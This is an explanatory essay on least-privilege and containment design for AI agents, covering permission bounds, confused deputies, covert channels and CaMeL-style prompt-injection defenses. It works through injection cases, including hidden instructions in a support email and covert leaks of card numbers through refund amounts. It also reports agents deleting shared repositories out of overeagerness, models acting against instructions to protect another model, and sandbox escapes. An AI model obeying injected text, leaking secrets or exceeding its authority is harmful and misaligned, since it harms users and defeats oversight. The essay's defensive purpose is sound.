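# Least-privilege design for autonomous AI systems

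## What an AI agent can affect, and the two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it finishes the task. Companies increasingly let agents work unattended, with nobody watching each step. An unattended agent with a company's passwords can delete the wrong database or pay the wrong person before anyone notices.

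Developers can reduce this risk by training or instructing the model to behave well, or by limiting what the agent can affect so that the damage stays small however it behaves. Least-privilege design takes the second approach. It gives an agent only the tools, credentials and network routes its task needs, and holds back the agent's effects on the outside world until someone approves them.

Training makes an AI agent less likely to fail, while limits on its access reduce the damage a failure could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides the risk of running an agent into the same two parts, likelihood and damage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as the models gain abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused outright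 to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access was routine by the time the paper was written.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something, such as run a command, or a final message to the user, which ends the cycle. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

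Most tool calls that matter need a credential, such as a password, key or token, to show a mail server or payment company that the request comes from someone entitled to make it. The model never needs to see the credential, because the harness, or a tool that the harness starts, attaches it to the outgoing request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that the person who asked for the task, the model that picked the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. The service often sees only whose credential it is, so a payment company can't tell a refund that a manager ordered from one that a model made up.

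A limit can be placed between the model's request and its effect. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes one such limit, summarizes the arrangement as "the model proposes, the runtime disposes". A component placed there that checks every tool call and can refuse it is called an enforcement point. Its usefulness depends on which calls actually pass through it. Codex runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a process can reach, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers run outside that sandbox and have to provide their own guardrails. Codex also describes the sandbox to the model in the prompt, which may prevent some futile attempts, but the sandbox would restrict commands just as well without the description.

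Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment, which covers where the agent runs and what files and systems it can reach. Attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool, so the other three layers also need careful design.

### A support agent that works overnight

Suppose an online shop puts an agent in charge of its support inbox from midnight to eight. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, issues refunds where the shop's rules allow them and sends replies. It uses a staff member's login, so it can do whatever that person can do in the shop's systems.

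| What the login allows | Does the job need it? | Narrowest version that still does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole support inbox | Yes | Read tonight's unanswered messages |
| Look up any order | Yes | Look up orders placed by the sender of the email at hand |
| Refund any amount to any account | Yes | Refund that order once, up to $100, to the card that paid for it |
| Send email to anyone | Yes | Reply to the sender, in the same thread |
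| Change customers' bank details | No | None |
| Export the customer database | No | None |
| Delete messages | No | None |
| Open any web address | No | None |

Each row is a permission, an action that the surrounding system will carry out if the agent requests it. Half of these permissions are unrelated to the job, and the rest are far broader than it requires. Removing some of the agent's tools doesn't narrow the overly broad permissions, because the agent still needs to issue refunds.

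Some of these actions have external effects, which are changes outside the agent's own workspace. Issuing a refund or sending a reply has an external effect, but drafting a reply does not, so a cautious shop could have the agent leave drafts for someone to send in the morning. The agent's authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through programs and people that act on its output, and it is broader than the permissions in the table. For example, the agent has no permission to ship parcels, but it can in effect ship them if the morning shift sends out whatever replacements the overnight replies have promised.

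### Four principles from 1975

The ideas behind the right-hand column date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, about large computers that many people shared. Nobody knew how to build such a system without flaws, so the paper offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of the principles apply directly to the support agent.

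Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed to do their job. The main reason is to limit damage, since a program that cannot export the customer database will not export it by accident. Least privilege also makes problems easier to trace. If refunds go missing overnight and only one program could have issued them, a shop knows which program to check.

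The principle of fail-safe defaults is to start from no access and list what is allowed, instead of starting from full access and listing what is forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that omissions from a list of allowed actions are easier to notice. If the shop forgets to allow refunds on gift cards, a customer complains and somebody quickly fixes the list. But if the shop leaves a web address off a list of forbidden ones, the omission goes unnoticed until somebody uses that address.

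Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, not just one when the agent starts up. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary even of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. Agent software often doesn't check every access. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely available toolkits for building agents, and of a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none of them, by default, checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. A shop that relied on the defaults would have a refund tool with no rule about who gets the refund. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output requesting that a merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's,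 and LangChain's normal machinery made the change. Developers can add a check themselves, and Stripe's own servers may do more than the public code does.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part of a system small and simple. Normal users do not try unwanted paths, so normal use does not reveal a mistake that opens one. Someone has to look for it, for instance by reading the code line by line, which is practical only when there is little code. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, was short enough to make one such bug possible to find. An early version refused payments above a ceiling but let through the special value that computers use for "not a number", because that value is never greater than anything. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

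Saltzer and Schroeder thought of these principles as warnings more than absolute rules, and least privilege assumes that somebody knows in advance what the job needs. That is true for the support agent, which does the same job every night, but a general assistant's needs are harder to predict. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers can declare a fixed set of permissions because an app has a fixed purpose. A user may tell an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker and then to summarise it. The two requests need different permissions, and the system has to infer them from the user's English while the agent's prompt already contains untrusted text from the tracker.

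### The confused deputy

A program that acts for several people at once poses a further difficulty. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* named this problem in 1988 and illustrated it with a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and users could choose which file received its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a user chose the billing file for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

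The user had no right to write to the billing file and never did so directly. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but in Hardy's analysis it became wrong when the compiler got its licence. From then on, the compiler had authority from both its owners and whoever was running it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was to pass capabilities instead of file names. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

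The support agent is a deputy of this kind. The shop gives it a refund key, but how it uses the key depends on emails from strangers. Suppose an email about a late parcel ends with a line in tiny grey type, addressed to "the assistant", saying that refunds for this customer now go to a different account. If the agent complies, it uses the shop's key to move the shop's money for someone who was never given the key. This is prompt injection, in which text in a web page, file or message gets an agent to follow instructions from someone other than its user.

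David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the form's contents through a separate channel that the database never interprets as a command. A language model has no such channel, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make the model better at ignoring planted instructions, but David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability entirely, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

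The shop also can't tell its agent to ignore every request in an email, because customers write to a support desk to request things. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents in general often have to take new instructions from what they read, such as tool manuals. In their view, a useful instruction differs from an attack in where it came from and how far it changes the task.

To judge the remaining factor, the size of the damage, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst case would be. With the staff login, the worst case is that a stranger gets the whole customer database. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Read strictly, this rule would take the refund tool away from an agent that reads strangers' emails,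 which would prevent it from doing much of its job. A milder reading seems workable, in which the agent can do only what the sender could have done through a web form. Many shops let customers claim a refund on their own order this way, so an attacker who controlled the agent would gain very little. Following Hardy's capabilities, the harness could give the agent a reference to the sender's orders along with each email, and no way to name any others. Surapani and colleagues agree that this discipline removes confused deputies by construction, though they found no agent framework that applies it from end to end.

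### Four causes of a harmful action

Attackers are only one source of trouble. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a reviewing system for the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. Translated to the shop, they look like this:

- Overeagerness. The agent understands the goal and goes further than anyone authorised. A customer complains about a late parcel, and the agent refunds everyone whose parcel was on the same van. In Anthropic's log of real incidents, an agent that a user had asked to "clean up old branches" of a code repository tried to delete the shared copies on the server.
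- An honest mistake. The agent misjudges what its action will affect, and deletes what it takes for a test record when the record belongs to a real customer.
- Prompt injection, as with the line in grey type.
- Misaligned goals. The agent pursues an end of its own, and edits the ticket history, say, so that its earlier errors do not come to light.

When Anthropic published this list in March 2026, it said that it did not currently see misaligned goals in practice. Its later reports make that statement look dated. In September, Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises, and called the behaviour misaligned, though narrow. The models pursued no aim beyond the assigned exercise, in some cases tried to stop the task, and never hid the evidence. Another Anthropic publication from that summer collects case studies of models that pursued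 their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

The four causes need quite different fixes inside the model, but Anthropic observes that blocking the action from outside works against all of them. For example, a check on refund destinations can stop a payment to the wrong account regardless of why the agent picked it. Mellafe Zuvic extends the point to a model that someone has secretly trained to misbehave on a trigger phrase, because the model still makes the same call and the same check refuses it. Similarly, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

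But blocking only prevents actions that the limit rules out. If a customer has two orders and the agent refunds the wrong one, every check in the right-hand column passes. A limit sets a maximum on the harm, which can be stated exactly using theory, but the agent can still make mistakes within the limit.

### Structural limits and behavioural safeguards

If the shop wants to cap refunds at $100, it can write that rule into the agent's instructions, or the model's developer can train the model to follow such rules. Both are behavioural safeguards, which are meant to keep the model from attempting harmful actions. The shop can also set a structural limit by putting the rule into the software that holds the payment key, which then rejects any refund over $100 whatever the model outputs.

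Behavioural safeguards work much of the time, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something yields a statistical guarantee, which holds with some probability that depends on the inputs. A guard that correctly refuses 99% of the time protects well against accidents but is much weaker against an attacker who can search for the remaining 1%. Surapani and colleagues add that nobody can verify a model's compliance against every possible input, so a prompt or a trained disposition does not count as an enforcement point. They still want the training as a first filter, so that the outside checks have less to catch. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic takes a similar view of its own products, with the environment setting the hard boundary.

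Structural limits work only if every relevant call passes through the check and the agent cannot rewrite the rule. Mellafe Zuvic insists that the list of approved accounts come from people and never, even indirectly, from a model's output, because the injected text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the list. A sandbox can stop an agent from wiping a disk, but as Surapani and colleagues point out, it cannot determine whether the user's task authorises a particular email. Checks are harder to get around when they are closer to the bank account or database than to the model, but they then have less information about the task behind a request. The shop still depends on the model to judge whether a particular customer deserves a refund.

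Automated reviewers fall between structural limits and behavioural safeguards. A reviewer is a second model that reads the agent's tool calls and allows or blocks them. Like a structural limit, it sits outside the agent, which cannot simply decide to skip it. But it relies on judgement, as a behavioural safeguard does, and can be wrong. In Anthropic's first tests, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, though its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that a system built on classification does not eliminate risk. A tired person clicking "approve" is similarly outside the agent and can also make mistakes.

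A security proof covers everything a model might do, but only if the proof's assumptions hold. Attack tests, prototypes and experiments on human approvers involve real models or real people, but cover only the situations that the researchers set up. Usage records and incident reports come from actual deployments. They are strong evidence that a failure can happen but weak evidence of how often, because companies choose what to publish. Surveys are weaker evidence still, because they record what organisations say they do.

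## Theory: what a limit on authority guarantees

The basic argument for limiting an agent's access doesn't depend on any facts about the model. Let P be the overnight support agent's set of permissions. From midnight on, the agent can use these permissions in any order and any number of times. R(P) is the set of all states of the world that it could bring about this way, including the one in which it does nothing. W(P) is the amount of harm, such as money lost, in the worst state in R(P).

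The model can act only through sequences of permitted actions, so the night ends in one of the states in R(P) and the harm cannot exceed W(P). Removing a permission never raises W(P), because the agent could already take every sequence of actions that remains available.

A smaller W(P) does not guarantee better results on an average night. If the shop removes the agent's permission to cancel a mistaken refund, the worst case stays the same, because a hostile agent would never have cancelled anything. But an honest agent can no longer correct its errors.

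The argument depends on three assumptions:

- Every action passes through the check. If the agent can also run commands that contact the payment company directly, it can reach states that nobody counted.
- Somebody has worked out R(P) correctly. An overestimate is harmless, since it only makes W(P) larger than necessary, but a single missed state could be the worst one.
- The agent cannot change the checks, including their code, the list of approved accounts and the limits themselves.

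Agents have got out of real sandboxes because one of these assumptions was false.

In security engineering, the blast radius of a failure is everything it can affect. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's blast radius depends on its credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, and on any services that will act for it. A warning in the prompt removes none of these, so it leaves W(P) unchanged.

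Theorems of this kind are easy to prove but hard to apply. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) contains one about a gate outside the model that admits exactly the actions that satisfy a declared policy and a ceiling on risk. It follows in one line from the definition of an admissible action. But the gate enforces the policy as written, so if the shop's policy mistakenly allows refunds to any account, the gate will allow them too, as long as they stay under the risk ceiling.

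### How often and how much

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 tickets a night and has a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrongful refund on each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful refund in a night is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86.5%. If better training cuts the error rate to 0.01%, the nightly chance drops to 18.1%, but the chance of at least one wrongful refund over 30 nights is still 99.8%.

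Suppose the account that pays the refunds holds $500,000. With no cap, the worst possible loss is $500,000. If the payment software refuses any refund that would take the night's total above $1,000, the worst possible loss is $1,000, whatever the error rate.

A limit on each refund would not achieve this, because at $100 per order, 2,000 tickets could still cost the shop $200,000. Limits on the total effect of an agent's actions are uncommon in practice, and Surapani and colleagues name them as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

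The 86.5% figure is also much less certain than the cap, which holds however often errors occur and whether or not they are independent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same formula, 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps before anyone reviews the work. The paper warns that h is hard to estimate, because harmful actions are rare and attackers try to make past rates useless as a guide. (It is mistaken in saying that doubling T more than doubles the chance of harm. The formula always gives less than double, and the chance is already 63.2% at 1,000 tickets.) The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful, since one misreading of the refund rules could spoil every ticket on the same night.

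The average loss still depends on how well the model behaves. At a 0.1% error rate, the shop should expect two wrongful refunds a night, costing at most $200 if each is limited to $100. A $1,000 cap hardly affects that average, but a better model would reduce it. The expected loss is at most the chance of a harmful night multiplied by W(P), so the shop gains from lowering either one.

The cap can also delay genuine refunds, because it covers only ten refunds of $100 a night and any further claims have to wait until morning. It also limits only each night's loss. If nobody checked the accounts for a year, an agent that wasted the full allowance every night would lose $365,000, so the limit on total loss depends on how often the shop checks.

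### Permission and authority

R(P) is harder to work out than a list of permissions, because an agent's authority is broader than its permissions. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with a password file that program A may read and program B may not. If A sends B copies of the file, B has the authority to read it without having the permission. Miller and Shapiro considered the difference enormous, and thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege was meant to minimise permissions or authority.

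Whether A sends the copies depends on its code. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on that code can assume that every program is hostile and passes on everything it can. If B could not get the passwords even under that assumption, it cannot get them whatever the programs' code does. Otherwise, the analyst can conclude only that B might get them.

The $1,000 limit in the refund example fails if the method is applied strictly. The support agent doesn't pay refunds itself but sends requests to the shop's payment software, which holds the key to the $500,000. If that software counts as hostile, the worst loss is $500,000 with or without the cap, so the $1,000 figure does depend on the payment software working correctly.

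Miller and Shapiro see nothing wrong with such dependence when there is good reason to trust the program. They criticise thirty years of security theory for leaving out programs whose purpose is to restrict others, such as a forwarder that relays messages until its owner switches it off. A nightly cap takes a few lines of code, and a person can read them to see what they do. Nobody can check a language model that way, so the bound replaces trust in the model with trust in a small amount of ordinary software. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority, with separate bounds for analyses that take programs' behaviour into account and analyses that look only at how the programs are connected.

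In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that a careless designer can write rules for passing on permissions that make it undecidable what a program might gain access to. Some readers take this to mean that nobody can ever calculate the answer, but Miller and Shapiro point out that researchers had already proved the question decidable for at least three systems.

### Permissions that combine

An agent that can read the shop's stored passwords and send email to anyone can mail the passwords to a stranger, although neither permission alone would let it leak them. The bound still holds, because R(P) covers sequences of actions and so includes the state in which the stranger has the passwords. But people who approve permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations, and an agent with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three to consider.

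*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a list of combinations of actions that must not occur in the same session. A component outside the model compares each request with what the agent has already done. For example, once the agent has read a confidential file, the component blocks it from sending email. Muruaga proves that no sequence of actions the component allows can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that people have listed every dangerous combination and the component handles requests one at a time. The proof also assumes that an attacker cannot work across sessions, so it does not cover an agent that saves passwords in a note during one session and emails them in the next.

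Muruaga tested the component by inserting the attacker's tool call into the agent's run, right after its first legitimate call, so that the test did not depend on any model resisting the attack. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four task areas. The agents' usefulness also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

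A shop can avoid some of that loss by narrowing permissions until the combination is harmless. If the support agent can look up only the sender's orders and write only to the sender, the two permissions together reveal nothing to customers except their own orders. Designs that track where each piece of information came from can be more selective and block only emails that contain something secret.

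### Combinations across several agents

The dangerous combination is sometimes split across agents. Suppose the shop adds a finance agent that approves refunds above $100 after reading the support agent's notes. The support agent still has no permission to issue a $5,000 refund, but it may be able to get one approved by writing a persuasive note.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewers who examine one agent's permissions at a time will miss such cases. Parisel would judge each agent by its "effective autonomy", meaning its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. A messaging link counts in both directions because even an agent that only assigns work to another receives a reply, which may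 contain an injected instruction.

Parisel counts only links that span a large enough part of the organisation. The method arranges the company's systems in a tree. Two resources that share only the root are 1/2 apart, and each further level they share divides the distance by four. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources. In Parisel's worked example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, so a wire transfer in one and a sensitive release file in the other are about 0.22 apart (1.75 × 1/8), which just meets the example's threshold for a link.

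A system then satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions that are further apart than a chosen budget.
- The company has explicitly authorised every link that counts.
- No group of agents can get around an approval or a required separation between parts of the company. For example, an agent that needs approval must not be able to influence the agent that grants it.

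If the shop's link is wide enough to count, it breaks the last condition, because the finance agent bases its approvals on notes written by the agent requesting them.

The idea is close to minimising authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense, applied to agents that read each other's work. It has gaps as a guarantee. Parisel demonstrates it on an invented company, where one agent writes its approval decisions into a queue that another agent reads. Parisel accepts that the two interact, but the method leaves the link out because the distance is only about 0.014. The distance also measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation, not how much damage an action does, so the distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero. A bound like W(P) would need to include every link, however short, and a separate estimate of harm. Least autonomy seems more useful for finding arrangements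 that deserve a closer look than as a guarantee.

The bound is easier to preserve when one agent delegates work to others. In Muruaga's scheme, a sub-agent receives only the permissions that both its parent and its own role have, and it inherits every prohibition. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could. The proof holds only if sub-agents inherit the parent's spending so far as well as its limits. If each new sub-agent started the night with a fresh $1,000 allowance, the support agent could create ten and pay out $10,000.

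### Channels that nobody intended

Limiting a program's actions does not necessarily stop it from leaking information. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even with files and messages blocked, the program could encode the data in the bill for its services or in when it locks a shared file. It could also send a signal by varying how heavily it uses the computer, which another program would detect as slowdowns. Lampson calls this last kind of path, which was never meant to carry information, a covert channel.

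A program that calls no other program cannot leak, but Lampson considered such isolation impractical. The alternative was to let the customer decide in advance everything that an outsider could observe, including the bill. That requires a complete list of channels, which Lampson doubted anyone could compile rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) that closing the covert channels would slow a system unreasonably, although the others could be closed with little overhead.

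The support agent also has such channels. Suppose the shop holds every reply until morning but pays refunds at once, and an attacker has placed four orders and injected an instruction. A refund between $0.01 and $100.00 can take 10,000 values, so each refund can convey four digits. Four refunds, all within the rules, can convey another customer's 16-digit card number.

Lampson's remedies still apply. If the order system sets the amount of each refund, the agent cannot use the amount to hide a message. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson also suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much a channel can carry. If refunds have to be multiples of $10, each one conveys a single digit, so leaking a sixteen-digit card number takes sixteen refunds.

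The limit on money holds despite covert channels, because they carry information, not payments. Secrecy is much harder to guarantee, and the most dependable protection is to keep the secret away from the agent. This matters most for passwords and keys, because whoever receives one can use it to do things the agent could not. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between runs, so an agent that keeps notes between tasks would not qualify as confined.

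### People who act on the output

An agent with no tools still produces text that people act on. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the most restricted such design, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions, and finds considerable challenges even there. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) argues that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers to gain more control over the world. That argument concerns powerful future systems with their own goals, but an ordinary agent that has misread a ticket or obeyed an injected instruction can mislead its readers just as effectively.

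Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two oracle designs to remove the problem. The first changes the system's goal so that it chooses its answers as if nobody would ever read them. The second can transmit only a small amount of information, much like Lampson's narrowed channel, and this restriction does not depend on the system's motives.

The reply for W(P) is to count whatever readers might do as part of the agent's authority, including the morning shift sending out replacements that the agent has promised. If the warehouse system lets staff send out at most 20 replacements a day, the agent cannot cause more than 20 a day, however convincing its promises are. But the bound then depends on the readers' own limits. When an agent writes briefings for a chief executive, the worst case is as bad as the worst decision the executive could make on false information, and taking away the agent's tools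 does not change that.

### Harm inside the permissions that a task needs

The scheme controls which permissions an agent can use and in which combinations, but not whether a permitted action is right, a limit Muruaga calls the alignment boundary. For example, an agent that has to issue refunds can still issue a wrong one within the rules.

Muruaga's tests suggest how often attacks can still succeed under such a limit. In addition to the rules on combinations, whoever starts a session can declare which resources and kinds of action the task involves, and the component then refuses everything else. This declaration reduced the success rate of attacks that tried to destroy something from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that tried to manipulate something from 90.5% to 12.1%. The attacks that still worked presumably used resources and actions that the declared task also needed.

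A limit on authority cannot reduce the worst-case harm below what the job itself makes possible. For the refund agent that harm is small, and the shop can choose its size by setting the cap. An agent that restores a hospital's records from backup must be able to overwrite them, so its worst case is severe even with the fewest possible permissions. The hospital can lower it by keeping the old records for a month, so that the harm can be reversed, or by holding the change until someone approves it, which relies partly on that person's judgement. Within the remaining limit, the harm the agent actually does depends on how well the model behaves.

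### When nobody knows the minimal set

The last objection concerns general assistants, whose needs change with each request. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested layers of containment, from a sandbox around each process to caps on spending. It describes the central challenge as finding the tightest sandbox that still lets the agent do its job.

W(P) is a true maximum for any set of permissions P, whether or not P is minimal. If the minimal set is unknown and an assistant is given too many permissions, the bound still holds, but it may be too high to offer much reassurance.

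To tighten the limit on an agent's authority, the system has to choose permissions for each task without letting injected text influence the choice. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the system could clear the agent's context before each task and work out its permissions again. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned so far. In Muruaga's scheme, the person who starts the session declares the task in advance, and the declaration can only narrow the permissions the agent already has.

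Hardy's remedy of passing capabilities instead of names can also reduce how much access a request needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two commands that can copy a file on Unix. The `cp` command receives two file names, so it needs access to any file the user might name, while `cat` can receive the two files already open and needs no other access. An assistant could work like `cat` if the user selected an issue in the project tracker and the harness passed it a reference to only that issue, so that the minimal set was part of the request.

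This works when the user can point to everything the task needs. People often want an assistant because they can't, as when they ask it to find out why last month's sales figures are wrong. The assistant then has to ask for more access as it works, and each grant can raise W(P). The bound is then only as reliable as the decisions of whoever answers those requests.

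## Designs with security proofs: keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Choosing an agent's permissions separately for each task only helps if injected text cannot influence the choice. Since 2023, researchers have proposed designs in which a model decides which tools to call before the system opens any untrusted text. These researchers assume that any model that reads a malicious email may follow its instructions, and they design the rest of the system so that doing so has little effect.

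### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, mediates between them.

To summarise an email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the message and store it as `$VAR1`, have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1` and store the result as `$VAR2`, then display `$VAR2`. The privileged model handles only the variable names. The controller can safely pass it the quarantined model's output only if software can verify that output, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that leaks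 text to the privileged model defeats it.

It also has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

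### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind researchers' answer was CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its workings:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
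2. A custom interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources, meaning where it came from, and its readers, meaning who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
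5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags and allows or refuses the call. A policy is a short function written in advance by people.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for combining such tags in a similar system. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. But a text's sources include everyone who contributed to any part of it.

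### One malicious email

For the overnight support agent, the privileged model might write this program, simplified here, from the shop's standing request:

```
for email in unanswered_emails():
    number = quarantined("Which order is this about?", email.text)
    order = look_up(number)
    wants = quarantined("Does the sender want a refund?", email.text)
    if wants and rules_allow(order):
        refund(order, to=order.card)
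    reply = quarantined("Answer the sender.", email.text, order)
    send(to=email.sender, text=reply)
```

A stranger now writes in about a late parcel and hides three instructions in grey type: upload the customer database to a web address, pay the refund into a new account, and treat the message as being about order 5521, which belongs to someone else. This example assumes that the quarantined model follows these instructions as far as it can.

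The upload never happens, because the program has no such step and the model that read the instruction has no tools. The program doesn't use the new account either, because it takes the card from the order record. If the privileged model had by mistake written a program that took the account from the email, the value would be labeled with the email as its source, and a policy that accepts only accounts from the order system would block the payment.

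The quarantined model still returns the false order number, 5521, which is well formed, so the interpreter looks it up. The refund policy must therefore refuse the refund unless the order's buyer sent the email. This check works only if the shop's mail server detects forged sender addresses. A stricter policy that refused every argument from an untrusted source would block all refunds, because every order number comes from an email.

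The reply is based on the stranger's email and on order 5521. The stranger may read the email, the buyer may read the order, and only the shop may read both, so the policy blocks sending the reply to the stranger.

The stranger can still get their own money back by lying about their parcel, and can influence the wording of the reply they receive, but they could do about as much with an ordinary dishonest email.

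### The guarantee and its assumptions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central property as control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the plan the program takes, but it cannot add a branch. This holds even if an attacker controls every word the quarantined model produces.

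The guarantee assumes that the user's request contains no malicious instructions. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a critique written for companies, Tallam and Miller (2025) object that attackers can trick employees into pasting in a harmful prompt. They also list side channels, which are similar to Lampson's covert channels. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the visits learns the number.

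The interpreter also has to track tags without error, and CaMeL's does not. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe a program that leaks whether a bank balance is above some threshold. It starts with two public variables, `tmp` and `rich`, both true. If the balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false, and CaMeL marks `tmp` as secret. If `tmp` is still true, the program sets `rich` to false. When the balance is high, the program skips this second step, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret, although its value now reveals the balance. The program can then send an email if `rich` is true. An attacker would struggle to get such a program written, because the model that writes it never reads the attacker's text, but the example shows that tag tracking is easy to get wrong.

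Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved that programs in it do not leak in this way. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that actually calls the model. Like most such proofs, it does not rule out leaks of information through whether a program finishes.

Classical secrecy proofs require that nothing an outsider receives depends on private data, so an agent that discloses data on purpose, such as a support agent that tells customers about their own orders, fails them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks.

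One of Dongol's machine-checked theorems concerns a check that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. Withdrawing the tools after the agent has read the email is too late. With this check, the agent is secure in this sense whatever its plan and whatever text its model follows, provided that each injection makes only one call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

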